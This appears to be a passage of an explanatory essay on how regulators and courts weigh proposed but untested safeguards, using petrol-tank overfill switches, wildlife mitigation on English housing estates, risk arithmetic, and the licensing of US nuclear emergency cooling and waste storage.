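# How review bodies weigh safeguards that are proposed but untested

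## What it means to give credit to an untested safeguard

Regulators, courts, government agencies and expert committees decide whether to allow activities that could do serious harm, such as starting a reactor, selling a medicine, building on the habitat of a protected species or releasing a powerful AI model. Applicants nearly always propose safeguards, but some do not exist yet and others have never been needed. How much these safeguards should count has long been a question in nuclear engineering, medicine and environmental law, and has recently become one in artificial intelligence.

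For example, a company might want to store petrol in large tanks next to an industrial estate. If a tank overfills, petrol spills out, vapour spreads, and a spark can ignite the vapour. The company proposes a switch that would automatically close the pipeline when the petrol reaches a certain height. Nobody has built this switch. The company has a drawing and an estimate that the switch would prevent 99 explosions in 100.

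The regulator has to decide how much credit to give the drawing. If it ignores the switch, it may turn down a depot that would have been safe, but if it treats the switch as already installed and working, it may license a depot that explodes. Waiting for better information amounts to refusing the depot in the meantime. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment in public life, makes the general point that the probabilities in this kind of work are often imprecise, contested and based on experts' qualitative judgments, but that decision-makers have nothing else to work with when doing nothing is just one of the options.

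### The terms

A *review body* is anyone who decides or advises on permission, such as a regulator, a court, an agency, an expert committee or a company's own safety board. A *safeguard* is any measure meant to make harm less likely or less severe. Environmental lawyers call it a mitigation. Chemical engineers say a team "takes credit for" a safeguard when it counts the safeguard in its assessment of a plant. *Are your credits worthy*, a paper on that practice, advises teams to make sure first that the safeguard is effective and auditable. *Credit*, then, is the amount by which a reviewer lowers the estimated risk because of a safeguard, and *residual risk* is the risk that remains after the reviewer has counted all the credits.

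*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance on petrol tanks, gives credit to a safeguard only if it is effective, independent and auditable. To be effective, it must detect the danger, determine what to do and do it in time. A high-level alarm alone is not effective because it cannot stop the flow of petrol. To be independent, the safeguard must not depend on the other safeguards or on whatever caused the accident. This prevents double counting. For example, if the accident begins with a stuck gauge, an alarm that relies on the same gauge gets no credit. Auditing the safeguard may involve a realistic functional test.

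### From an idea to a record

"Untested" covers a wide range of readiness. Engineers grade new technology on a scale of nine readiness levels, which grew out of a seven-level scale that a NASA researcher devised in 1974. The US Government Accountability Office's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) explains how to place a technology on the scale, and the National Academies' *Table of Technology Readiness Levels* describes each level in a few words. A six-level scale is enough for judging safeguards, though its levels match the nine only approximately.

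| Rung | Readiness level | The tank switch at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | 1 | A float could trip a valve before the tank overflows |
| Design | 2 | Drawings, with a calculation of how fast the valve must close |
| Prototype | 3 | One switch on a bench, which moves when someone lifts the float |
| Laboratory tests | 4 to 6 | Repeated trials on a test rig, with realistic pipes and valves |
| Tests in real conditions | 7 and 8 | Trials on a working tank, with petrol, in winter, with the usual staff |
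| Use with a record | 9 | Years of service on many tanks, with a log of the failures |

The step from the fourth rung to the fifth is easy to overlook. Level 6 requires a demonstration in a "relevant environment", which can be a high-fidelity laboratory or a simulated operating environment, according to the description that the National Academies print. Level 7 requires a demonstration in an operational environment. GAO says a technology is typically ready to go into a product at level 6 at the earliest, and preferably at level 7. It also found that costs grew and schedules slipped in many federal programmes because managers had been too optimistic about maturing a technology.

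A readiness level records what kind of test a device has been through, not how much risk it removes, so a reviewer cannot determine the credit from the level alone. A technology's level can also fall. GAO counts an established technology as new when someone puts it to a new use, and a switch that has worked well on water tanks for twenty years returns to a middle level when it moves to petrol. *Validation* therefore means evidence, from tests or use under relevant conditions, that a safeguard does what its developer claims. The petrol guidance similarly warns that manufacturers' performance figures may come from an idealised setting and considerably overstate how well the component performs.

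### Will it happen, and will it work?

A reviewer who looks at the drawing of the switch can doubt two things. *Certainty of implementation* is the reviewer's confidence that the company will put the safeguard in place and maintain it, and *certainty of effectiveness* is the reviewer's confidence that it will work once in place. The *Policy for Evaluation of Conservation Efforts When Making Listing Decisions* (2003), from the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service, makes both formal criteria for judging conservation promises. Food safety has the same distinction under other names. The Codex, the international food standards, defines validation as evidence that a measure can control a hazard "if properly implemented", and verification as establishing whether it is or has been operating as intended (definitions reprinted in Food Safety Magazine).

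Reviewers need different evidence to judge whether a safeguard will be implemented and whether it will work. For implementation, they look for funding, legal authority, a schedule, someone who will inspect, and above all how often developers have kept similar promises. For effectiveness, they look for trials, comparisons with and without the safeguard, and failure records. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other, since a company may sign a contract for a switch that fails to trip, or refuse to pay for one that passed every trial.

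English housebuilding offers rare figures on both, and they show that a legal duty does not make implementation certain. Planning permission for a housing estate comes with legally binding conditions to help wildlife. In the summer of 2024, researchers visited 42 new estates and found 53% of the required features, the University of Sheffield's *New housing developments failing to protect wildlife* reports. Three quarters of the bird and bat boxes were missing, as was every bug box. Scores for individual sites ranged from zero to 95%. The overall figure drops to 34% without the newly planted trees, according to the *Lost Nature Summary* (2025) from Wild Justice, the campaign group that published the survey. Wild Justice has a cause to argue, but the method was simple. Researchers took the planning documents to each site and counted the features they found.

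Even the boxes that are installed may not help. Hunter, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence shortfalls in the recommendations and guidance underpinning ecological mitigation*, collected 446 recommendations, covering 65 kinds of wildlife safeguard, from the ecological reports behind 50 English housing applications. When they looked up the safeguards in a database of conservation studies, over half had never been empirically evaluated, and only 13 had been assessed as beneficial. Most of the recommendations rested on published guidance, but fewer than a tenth of the texts behind that guidance were tests of whether a measure works, and some of the guidance documents cited one another in circles. The sample comes from only two neighbouring councils. A measure that nobody has evaluated may work very well, but the reviewers who accepted these measures mostly had no way of knowing.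 Hunter and colleagues also cite an analysis of lofts that developers had built for bats as a condition of their licences. These safeguards were already in place, so only their effect was in doubt, and 52% of the lofts contained bats.

Implementation includes upkeep, as a failure at a real petrol depot shows. In July 2004 contractors fitted a new overfill switch to Tank 912 at Buncefield, north of London. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The contractors seem to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off, so the switch was effectively disabled after its periodic tests. A reviewer using a checklist would still have marked the switch as in place. On 11 December 2005 the tank's ordinary gauge stuck, the switch did not work, and more than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped before the vapour exploded, injuring over 40 people. *Buncefield*,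 the official account by Britain's regulators of major industrial hazards (the COMAH Competent Authority), blames the supplier for never explaining what the padlock was for and the contractors for not finding out.

### What a review body can decide

The simplest option is to give no credit and assess the project as if the safeguard were absent. Under the petrol guidance, occasional, ad hoc checks by staff get no credit. Giving full credit means accepting the developer's figure as it stands, and giving partial credit means discounting it. Under the same guidance, an analyst can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for protective instruments that fall short of the relevant engineering standard, however good the maker thinks they are. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) takes a flat 4 decibels off the makers' figures for ear protectors to allow for real workplaces. Both discounts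 are crude, but a reviewer can apply them without knowing exactly how good the particular device is.

A review body can also attach duties to its permission. *Conditional approval* lets the project start but requires something from the developer later, such as a study, test or report. The housing estates had this kind of approval, and its weakness is that the houses are already built by the time anyone counts the bat boxes. Under *staged permission*, the developer gets approval for one step at a time, and each step requires evidence from the one before. GAO describes large public projects that work this way, with "stage gates" that a project passes only on the basis of test reports and other documents. The equivalent in AI is staged deployment. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), a classification of safety measures, defines it as requiring safety validation before a developer widens access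 to a system or expands its capabilities.

A *prohibition*, unlike a decision to give no credit, is a refusal that no proposed safeguard can lift while the rule stands. A company whose switch was given no credit can reapply the next year with test results, and it may get its licence anyway if the risk without the switch is low enough. Under a prohibition, test results make no difference until someone changes the rule.

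### The arithmetic of a promise

Let R be the risk without protection, p the chance that the safeguard is in place when the danger comes, and e the fraction of the risk that it removes if it is there. With chance p the remaining risk is R(1 − e), and with chance 1 − p it is the whole of R. Weighting the two cases by their chances and adding them gives

residual risk = R(1 − p × e).

Suppose the depot has a 1 in 100 chance of an explosion over its lifetime and the switch removes 99% of that.

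| What the reviewer believes | Residual risk | Compared with the promise |
|---|---|---|
| The switch is certain to be there and removes 99% | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 99% chance that it is there | 0.000199 | about 2 times |
| 80% chance that it is there | 0.00208 | about 21 times |
| 80% chance that it is there, and it removes 99.99% | 0.00200 | about 20 times |
| Certain to be there, with an even chance that it removes 99% or only 50% | 0.00255 | about 26 times |

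One percentage point of doubt about installation doubles the risk, because a safeguard that removes 99% of a danger leaves only one part in a hundred. Any doubt that lets two or three parts back in adds more risk than the safeguard was supposed to leave. In the last row, nearly all of the risk, 0.0025 out of 0.00255, comes from the possibility that the switch is mediocre. The fourth row shows that when the doubt is about installation, a better switch barely reduces the risk, so developers should spend the money on making sure that somebody installs it.

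Ear protectors show the same thing on a small scale. HSE's *Removal of hearing protectors severely reduces protection* gives the example of a pair that cuts noise by 25 decibels, blocking about 99.7% of the sound energy. A worker takes the pair off for two minutes during an hour of noisy work. Here p is 58/60, and the formula gives a dose of sound energy more than eleven times what it would have been with the protectors on throughout, which lowers the effective noise reduction over the hour to about 14 decibels.

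Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made the argument in general form, for scientific reports that put the chance of a catastrophe very low. Such a report gives the probability of the catastrophe X on the assumption that its own argument A is sound. The reader needs the overall probability:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If its argument has a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening given such a flaw, the total chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not a harsh assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 scientific papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as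 the leading ones.

The switch could work better than its makers think, but that would reduce the estimated risk very little. A perfect switch would remove the last 0.0001, while a useless one would add 0.0099. This asymmetry arises when a safeguard is claimed to remove nearly all the risk. If the company had said that its switch removes half the risk, allowing for an 80% chance of installation would raise the residual risk from 0.005 to 0.006, a difference too small to worry about.

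A switch with an 80% chance of being installed still cuts the danger almost to a fifth, from 0.01 to 0.00208, so a reviewer who gives it no credit is also wrong, overstating the danger by a factor of nearly five. If the regulator will tolerate 1 in 1,000, the depot passes easily on full credit but fails at 80%, and the company would have to raise the chance of installation to about 91%. The formula may also understate the danger, because it treats R as fixed, while people rely on protection they believe they have. At Buncefield the control room staff habitually relied on the alarms to tell them when a tank was filling up, so the supervisor had no warning when the gauge stuck.

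The harder problem is that reviewers seldom know p or e. Tests can sometimes settle e quickly. If the switch in the last row of the table passes ten realistic trials in a row, the reviewer can nearly rule out that it works only half the time, since such a switch would pass all ten about once in a thousand attempts. The residual risk then falls from 0.00255 to about 0.000105. Ten trials are enough only because the example allows just two success rates, and they are far apart. Showing from trials alone, with 95% confidence, that a switch works at least 99% of the time takes about 300 trials without a failure, under conditions like those of a real overflow.

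Trials alone cannot show that a system will almost never fail, so the reviewer also has to rely on confidence in how it was designed. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, show how to combine the two. A reviewer who starts out 95% confident that a system has no critical faults, and then sees it complete a period of proper random testing without failure, can expect it to run without failure for about ten times as long again under the same conditions. The reviewer can conclude much less before the system has run at all. Strigini (2023), in a workshop talk on safety claims, gave the example of a reviewer who is 90% confident that the risk per flight is at most one in a million. At the start of operation, the true risk could still be as high as about one in ten, because nobody knows how bad the system is if the argument for it is wrong. That figure is an upper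 limit rather than a best guess, and it falls as safe flights accumulate.

No trial of the switch will settle p, because p depends on what a company does years from now, perhaps under new owners or with half the maintenance staff. The record of other developers helps, but it ranges from zero to 95% across 42 housing estates, so p remains quite uncertain. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* that safety claims can rarely be made with certainty, and that expert judgment will remain an important part of them.

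## Emergency cooling in US nuclear reactors, approved before full-scale tests

In the 1960s and 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress had told both to promote and to regulate nuclear power, licensed dozens of plants that depended on emergency cooling systems. A company can test an overfill switch by tripping it hundreds of times, but nobody can test emergency cooling by breaking the largest pipe of a finished nuclear plant. The licences also assumed a waste repository that nobody had built, but the repository was not needed for years, while the cooling had to work within about a minute.

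### What emergency cooling has to do

In the usual American design, water flows past tens of thousands of thin rods. Each rod is a tube of zirconium alloy, the *cladding*, filled with pellets of uranium oxide. The water carries off heat to drive the turbines, and it keeps the cladding at around 600°F (315°C). A loss-of-coolant accident then goes like this:

1. A large pipe breaks. The water inside is hot and under high pressure, so much of it turns to steam and rushes out. Engineers call this stage the *blowdown*.
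2. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat, at first about 7% of full power. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is 210 megawatts.
3. The cladding heats up within seconds. If it gets hot enough, the zirconium reacts with steam, which produces hydrogen and more heat and makes the cladding brittle.
4. The emergency core cooling system, a set of tanks, pumps, pipes and valves, forces fresh water into the reactor vessel to cover the core again.
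5. If the water comes too late, the brittle rods can shatter and collapse into a heap that water cannot get through. The fuel then melts, and it may melt its way out of the steel vessel.

In the early 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was not very worried that a reactor accident would release radioactivity outside the plant, because a containment building of steel and concrete surrounded the reactor. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history sponsored by the nuclear regulator, describes how that confidence ended. Dresden II in Illinois, at 715 megawatts of electricity, was considerably larger than any plant the AEC had previously licensed. Indian Point II, near New York, was to produce 916 megawatts, three times the output of the reactor already on the site. Larger cores give off more heat after shutdown, and the manufacturers had not enlarged their containment buildings to match.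 In 1966 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of outside experts that reviewed licence applications, asked what would happen if such a core melted, and neither General Electric nor Westinghouse had a satisfactory answer. The following year an AEC task force conceded that a melted core might get through the containment.

A failure of emergency cooling could cause containment to fail too, so containment was no longer an independent safeguard by the standard of the petrol guidance. Licences now depended on the cooling system. The task force thought the existing designs reliable enough, based on small laboratory experiments. The AEC's regulatory staff told the ACRS that the test data were inadequate, but it was confident enough in its own caution to keep granting construction permits.

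The AEC planned to get better data from LOFT (the Loss-of-Fluid Test), a small reactor in Idaho in which researchers would cause the accident on purpose. It at first hoped to have LOFT ready by 1965, but by early 1970 it expected the main experiments in late 1974. Redesign and poor management by the contractor caused much of the delay. The AEC was also moving money to a new type of reactor, the fast breeder, and its annual spending on safety research for ordinary reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million. Licensing reactors before the tests were done made the tests harder to fund, because federal budget officials asked why safety research should cost more each year when the AEC was already licensing reactors as safe.

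### The Semiscale tests

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four experiments on a rig called Semiscale. Its core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and was heated by electricity instead of uranium. The researchers let the hot water escape through a simulated pipe break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure in the vessel kept about 90 percent of the emergency water from reaching the core, and that water ran out through the break.

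Defenders of the reactors reasonably replied that the Semiscale test rig had only one loop of pipework, so water that could not get into the core could easily escape through the break. A commercial reactor has two to four loops, and water might reach the core through the unbroken ones. But if the rig was too unlike a reactor for its results to count against emergency cooling, a successful test on it would also have been weak evidence that the cooling worked.

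The result cast more doubt on the computer programs. Engineers could not test the cooling of a real plant, so they calculated it, and none of their methods had predicted what happened on the rig. One scientist who worked on the experiments said that his colleagues felt fairly sure they could flood a real core but could not quantify the margin of safety.

At about the same time, the AEC's Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that hot fuel rods might swell by more than 100%, which could choke the channels between them. Industry experiments had indicated swelling of no more than 60%. Manufacturers also held that the cladding would survive up to 2,700°F, but the laboratory measured significant embrittlement after two minutes at 2,500°F and after 35 minutes at only 1,950°F.

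### The interim criteria of June 1971

The AEC tried to keep the Semiscale results quiet, but the *Washington Post* put them on its front page on 26 May 1971. The AEC then moved quickly, with more than fifty plant applications under review, some regions short of electricity, and a congressional committee about to hold hearings on slow licensing. On 19 June, before its own task force had finished studying the problem, it announced interim criteria for emergency cooling, which took effect on publication ten days later.

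Each plant's owner had to show by calculation that the cladding would stay below 2,300°F after a pipe break and that no more than 1% of it would react with water or steam. The core had to keep a shape that water could still cool, and the cooling had to last as long as the fuel gave off dangerous heat. The calculation also had to treat all the emergency water injected during the blowdown, a quarter to a third of the supply, as lost. Some reactors could pass only at lower power. Walker gives estimates of a 7 or 8% cut at two reactors at Turkey Point in Florida and 2% at Indian Point II.

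Critics suspected that the AEC had written the criteria to fit the plants it wanted to license. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, which takes the challengers' side, presents the criteria as remarkably convenient for the industry, because every reactor already running or up for a licence could meet them. The suspicion is reasonable, since Walker, who is far less hostile to the AEC, also concludes that it published the criteria so quickly mainly for political reasons. Still, the power cuts were real, and the assumption about lost water came directly from the Semiscale tests.

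The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gave the criteria a lukewarm endorsement. Its *Report on Interim Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1972) described some provisions as clearly conservative and others as ones that "may not be conservative", and judged the whole adequate for interim use. Extra pessimism about one part of the accident had to make up for possible optimism about another, and no available experiment could show whether it did.

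### Doubts from the AEC's own laboratories

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked the criteria at once. In December 1971 the board considering an operating licence for Indian Point II announced that it lacked the information to grant one. To avoid arguing the same issue for every plant, the AEC called national hearings, which opened in January 1972 and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

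The most awkward testimony for the AEC came from its own staff. Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, who ran the branch that analysed the performance of reactor systems, had warned their superiors before the criteria came out that the computer programs could not support a licensing decision. Colmar wanted reactors to run at reduced power until researchers had better experimental data. Norman Lauben, who had served on the task force behind the criteria, testified that changing one variable by as little as 20% might turn an acceptable result into a meltdown. Other witnesses put the uncertainty in that variable at about 20%. The task force's chairman disagreed with Lauben's conclusion but admitted that Lauben understood the matter better than he did.

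P. L. Rittenhouse, a metallurgist at Oak Ridge, read out the names of 28 people in the field who he said shared his reservations. The laboratory's director, Alvin Weinberg, wrote to the AEC's chairman that he distrusted very elaborate calculations of complex situations when nobody had checked them with full-scale experiments.

Most of these experts said that nobody knew how much margin emergency cooling had, and another run of the same programs could not answer that. They were not predicting that the cooling would fail. By contrast, General Electric wanted the criteria made no stricter, and all the other manufacturers wanted them weakened.

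Counting the witnesses on each side would be misleading because some had reason to be careful about what they said. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research at the Idaho site, testified that AEC headquarters kept his laboratory from discussing its views on safety openly in its reports. The president of the company that employed him had warned staff that they could lose their jobs if their testimony damaged relations with the AEC. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973), the regulatory staff defended the hearings, noting that they had released internal memoranda and put dissenting colleagues on the stand, and that the challengers had received over 50 of the 122 hearing days to question other people's witnesses. But in autumn 1972, while the hearings were still under way, the AEC had told its local boards to set the cooling issue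 aside and proceed with licensing seventeen new plants.

### How pessimistic assumptions earn credit

The AEC issued its final rule on 28 December 1973, largely as its staff had proposed. The rule's figures are in Part 50 of the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

| Calculated result | Interim criteria, 1971 | Final rule, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Hottest cladding | At most 2,300°F (1,260°C) | At most 2,200°F (1,204°C) |
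| Oxidation at any one spot | No separate limit | At most 17% of the cladding's thickness |
| Reaction with water or steam across the core | At most 1% of the cladding | Hydrogen from at most 1% of the cladding |
| Shape of the core | Water can still cool it | Water can still cool it |
| Long-term cooling | For as long as the fuel needs it | For as long as the fuel needs it |

The 17% limit on oxidation accounts for how long the cladding stays hot. Oxidation eats into the tube wall and makes it brittle, and it continues until the metal cools. Cladding that sits at 1,950°F for half an hour would meet a limit on peak temperature but might still shatter when cold water hits it.

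Limits on a calculation mean little unless someone also controls the calculation. The rule therefore came with a long list of things that a company had to assume, known as Appendix K. These are some of them:

| Uncertain point | What the calculation has to assume |
|---|---|
| Size of the break | Anything up to the largest pipe parting completely, with water pouring from both ends |
| Power before the accident | 2% above the licensed level |
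| Heat from the fuel after shutdown | 20% above the standard values of the time |
| Emergency water that misses the core | All the water injected until the outrush of steam can no longer sweep it away |
| Condition of the equipment | The most damaging single failure has happened |
| Swelling and bursting of rods | No less than experiments indicate |
| Early return of good cooling | None during the blowdown at a spot that has lost it, even if the program predicts it |

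After Semiscale, for example, nobody knew what share of the early emergency water would reach the core of a real reactor. The company did not have to find out, but assumed that none would and then had to show that the water arriving later would still keep the hottest cladding under 2,200°F. If the calculated temperature was too high, the company could add better equipment or run the reactor at lower power, so that the fuel held less heat when the accident began. The calculation also added 20% to the heat expected after shutdown. In the earlier example of 210 megawatts, this meant showing that the emergency water could remove another 42 megawatts.

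Appendix K gives partial credit, like the flat discount on ear protectors, but it ties each deduction to a particular gap in knowledge, so a company may be able to reduce a deduction by running an experiment. In its *Report on Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1973), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards acknowledged evidence for less restrictive assumptions but asked for a more substantial demonstration before anyone relaxed the existing ones. The committee also thought that initial power limits might be appropriate for the new, larger reactors while operators gained experience.

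The method's weakness is that pessimistic assumptions cover only problems somebody has already thought of. Before the winter of 1970, the safety calculations did not allow for emergency water bypassing the core on that scale. They would not have covered the next unexpected problem either, and the only protection against it was whatever margin the other assumptions left.

The AEC also ruled that the causes and likelihood of a pipe break were outside the scope of the hearings, and told participants to take the accident as given. That kept the discussion to whether the cooling would work, but it meant that nobody tested the AEC's repeated assurance that the accident was very unlikely.

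### The demand to shut twenty plants

In 1973 the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and the environmental group Friends of the Earth tried to have twenty operating plants shut down or restricted to lower power. A district court sent them to the AEC, which denied their request, and they appealed. By the time the appeals court in Washington ruled, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had replaced the AEC as the regulator.

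One of the AEC's general regulations required every reactor to have a system that provides "abundant emergency core cooling". The challengers argued that the AEC had never found that the twenty plants met this requirement. They said it had found only that the plants met the interim criteria, which did not ensure that the cooling would work.

The AEC replied that no regulator could guarantee a life without risk, and that the law required "reasonable assurance" of safety. Judge Robinson agreed in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). The Supreme Court had accepted that standard in 1961. The general regulation set a goal, and the interim criteria specified in numbers what it required, so a finding that a plant met those numbers was enough.

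Robinson also thought that the challengers had used the wrong procedure. They had not taken part in the hearings on the criteria or asked a court to review the criteria directly. They also wanted drastic emergency relief while the AEC was still studying the matter, and courts defer to a regulator in that situation if its decision has reasonable support. He found that support in the record, where the vast majority of witnesses had backed the criteria for interim use. He added that a regulator could hardly look into stricter rules if it had to shut plants whenever it heard testimony in favour of them.

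That last point is the strongest in the opinion. If a regulator had to close plants whenever it asked whether they were safe enough, it would stop asking. The court's reliance on the weight of expert testimony is less convincing, because some of the AEC's experts had been uncomfortable speaking freely. The judges decided only that the AEC was entitled to think, on the evidence it had, that emergency cooling would work. That standard is much easier to meet than showing that it would work.

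### What LOFT found

LOFT ran its first large pipe-break test with a nuclear core in December 1978, eight years after Semiscale. *Seventies*, a history of reactor safety research, puts LOFT's power at 50 megawatts of heat, one-sixtieth of the roughly 3,000 in a commercial reactor, so even this test was not full-scale. By the end of 1982 researchers had completed 43 tests there, with and without nuclear fuel, covering large and small breaks and several other kinds of accident.

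The large-break tests showed that Appendix K was pessimistic, as intended. Real cores cooled better than its prescribed calculations predicted. In the early nuclear tests, water rewetted the hot fuel during the blowdown, an early return of cooling that Appendix K required companies to ignore. Researchers then checked the computer programs against the measurements and used the programs to work out how a full-size plant would differ from the model.

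Since 1988 the NRC has allowed companies to use a realistic calculation instead of the conservative Appendix K method, provided that they state the uncertainty and show a high probability of staying within the limits. The NRC accepts 95% in its guidance. Companies may still use Appendix K. For the realistic calculation, they commonly run the program 59 times with the uncertain inputs drawn at random. A plant that would exceed 2,200°F in more than 5% of cases has less than a 5% chance of staying within that limit in all 59 runs, because 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times is about 0.048. These runs simulate the cooling system rather than test it, so they cover only the uncertainties that somebody has put into the program, and they are only as good as the experiments behind it.

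### Was the AEC right?

The LOFT tests showed that the safety margin was large enough for the accident it was meant to cover, but they are much weaker evidence that the AEC was right to approve the cooling systems before the tests. In 1971 the AEC did not know how the tests would come out. On a smaller test rig, the emergency water had failed to reach the core, and computer programs had not predicted this. The AEC responded by assuming in its safety calculations that this water would be lost, cutting the power of some plants, and tightening the rules again two years later. That was a defensible choice for a regulator that could not wait.

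The case for the licences granted before June 1971 is much weaker. Those plants received credit for emergency cooling based on calculations without the new deductions, and a good result in 1978 does not make that reasoning sound. Nor does it excuse the AEC for letting LOFT slip for more than a decade while more reactors were built, when it had called the project essential since the early 1960s. No American power reactor's largest pipe broke during that time, either because such breaks are very rare or because the country was lucky. Emergency cooling played no part in preventing them, and no full-size system has been tested by such a break since.

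In March 1979, three months after LOFT's first nuclear test, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and the reactor slowly lost water. The emergency system started as designed and could have worked, but the operators, confused by their instruments, cut back its flow. A large part of the core melted, though the containment held. A decade of argument had been about the system's effectiveness, specifically whether its water would reach the core after a huge break, but this accident involved a slow loss of water and a failure of implementation.

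### The rules for new designs

American law has long allowed a company to start building a reactor before resolving every safety question. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) explains that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) adopted a two-step process in the 1950s, with a construction permit first and an operating licence later, because the technology was too new to settle every safety question and the government wanted it quickly. Officials knew this approach was debatable but saw no alternative.

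Section 50.35 of the regulations still works this way. The NRC may grant a construction permit for an unfinished design if the applicant has described the main safety features and will supply the missing information later. The applicant must name any safety feature that still needs research and commit to a research programme reasonably designed to answer the open questions. The NRC must also have reasonable assurance that those questions will be answered by the time construction is due to finish. The permit does not approve the safety of any design feature unless the applicant has asked for that approval and the permit includes it.

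Section 50.43(e) requires proof at the next step. It covers operating licences and several other approvals, but not construction permits, for reactors that differ significantly from older water-cooled designs or use novel safety methods. Applicants can meet the requirement in one of two ways. The first is to demonstrate each safety feature through analysis, tests, experience or some combination, show that the features do not interfere with one another, and supply enough data to check the computer programs for both normal operation and accidents. The second is to test a prototype plant, which the eCFR defines as similar to the final design "in all features and size", though it may have extra protection for the public and staff during the tests.

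The demand for data to check the programs addresses the weakness that Semiscale exposed. The worry about interference also has a case behind it, the 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan. The reactor used liquid sodium as its coolant, and designers had installed pieces of zirconium to spread out molten fuel in an accident. Two pieces of this safeguard broke loose and blocked the coolant, causing two of the 103 fuel assemblies to partly melt. The Supreme Court had upheld the reactor's construction permit in the 1961 decision that Judge Robinson later relied on.

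The NRC has recently applied these rules to another sodium-cooled reactor. On 4 March 2026 the NRC (2026) authorised a construction permit for Kemmerer Unit 1 in Wyoming, which TerraPower is building to its Natrium design. It was the first US permit in more than 40 years for a commercial reactor not cooled by ordinary water. Sodium boils at a much higher temperature than water, so the reactor does not need high pressure and a broken pipe would not cause a blowdown. But sodium can burn or explode on contact with air or water. Much of the evidence from Semiscale and LOFT does not apply to this design.

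The ACRS reported on the design in November 2025, and NRC staff addressed the findings under section 50.35 in a paper for the commissioners. The commissioners found no safety reason to withhold the permit, but stressed in an order quoted by Power Magazine that their decision "does not constitute approval of the design". TerraPower can therefore build, but it gets no credit yet for safety features it still has to prove. The details of the next step may change because the NRC is revising Part 50 under an executive order that calls for faster licensing.

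Construction began in April 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026). The company's chief executive already describes the plant as the blueprint for a fleet. If the evidence for a safety feature falls short when TerraPower applies to operate the plant, the NRC will have to refuse or restrict it after the owner has spent the money to build it and while customers are waiting for the electricity. The AEC was in a similar position in the spring of 1971.

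## Reactor licences that relied on a waste repository not yet built

The emergency cooling systems of the 1970s were installed in the plants, even if their tests were disputed. The same licences also relied on a *geologic repository*, a set of chambers deep underground where rock and engineered barriers would keep used fuel away from people. In the 1970s the repository had not been built and had no approved site, and in the United States this is still the case. Since there was nothing to test, the regulator had to judge whether another part of the government would one day build it.

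### Why the storage pools filled up

After four to six years in a reactor, fuel is hot and so radioactive that it could kill a person standing beside it within minutes. Operators put this *spent fuel* into a deep pool of water at the plant. After about five years they can move it into *dry casks*, steel containers inside concrete ones, which need no pumps to stay cool. The fuel remains radioactive for thousands of years.

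When regulators licensed the plants of that period, they expected spent fuel to leave the site once it had cooled enough to transport, either for burial or for *reprocessing*, which extracts the usable uranium and plutonium. The plants therefore had small storage pools. But in 1977 President Carter indefinitely suspended commercial reprocessing out of concern that the plutonium could contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, and there was no repository where the fuel could be buried.

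The lack of a repository was already changing conditions at two plants. Vermont Yankee had room for 600 spent fuel assemblies and, without more storage, would have had to shut down in August 1978. Prairie Island in Minnesota had room for 198 from its two reactors and faced shutdown by the spring of 1979. The operators of both plants asked the NRC for permission to install racks that held the assemblies closer together, which would raise the limits in the same pools to 2,000 at Vermont Yankee and 687 at Prairie Island.

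### The 1977 statement and Minnesota v. NRC

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked the NRC to determine whether anyone could dispose of the waste safely, and to grant no more operating licences until it had an answer. The NRC refused in July 1977, holding that the law did not require such a finding before licensing. But it said that, as a matter of policy, it would not continue to license reactors without "reasonable confidence" that safe disposal would come in due course. It based that confidence on a description of the federal disposal programme and held no hearing.

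Opponents of the new racks argued that the two plants might become permanent waste stores. An NRC appeal board replied that the 1977 statement had settled the point, and that the board had to presume a repository would be available when needed. The board admitted that it was not certain what it would have decided on its own. Commissioner Bradford objected that no evidentiary hearing had ever tested the conclusion the board relied on.

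In *State of Minnesota v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979), Judge Leventhal of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sent the question back to the NRC. He agreed that the NRC could answer it once for all plants, and accepted that the answer could never be more than a prediction. But the NRC had to consider whether there was reasonable assurance of an off-site solution by 2007 to 2009, when the two plants' licences would expire, and if not, whether the fuel could stay safely where it was. He left the new racks in place because cancelling them would in effect have shut the plants.

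Leventhal also noted that a federal review group had warned, in a report issued two months earlier, that local resistance to waste sites might be harder to overcome than the remaining technical problems. This warning proved more accurate than any forecast the NRC made over the next thirty years.

### A date that kept moving

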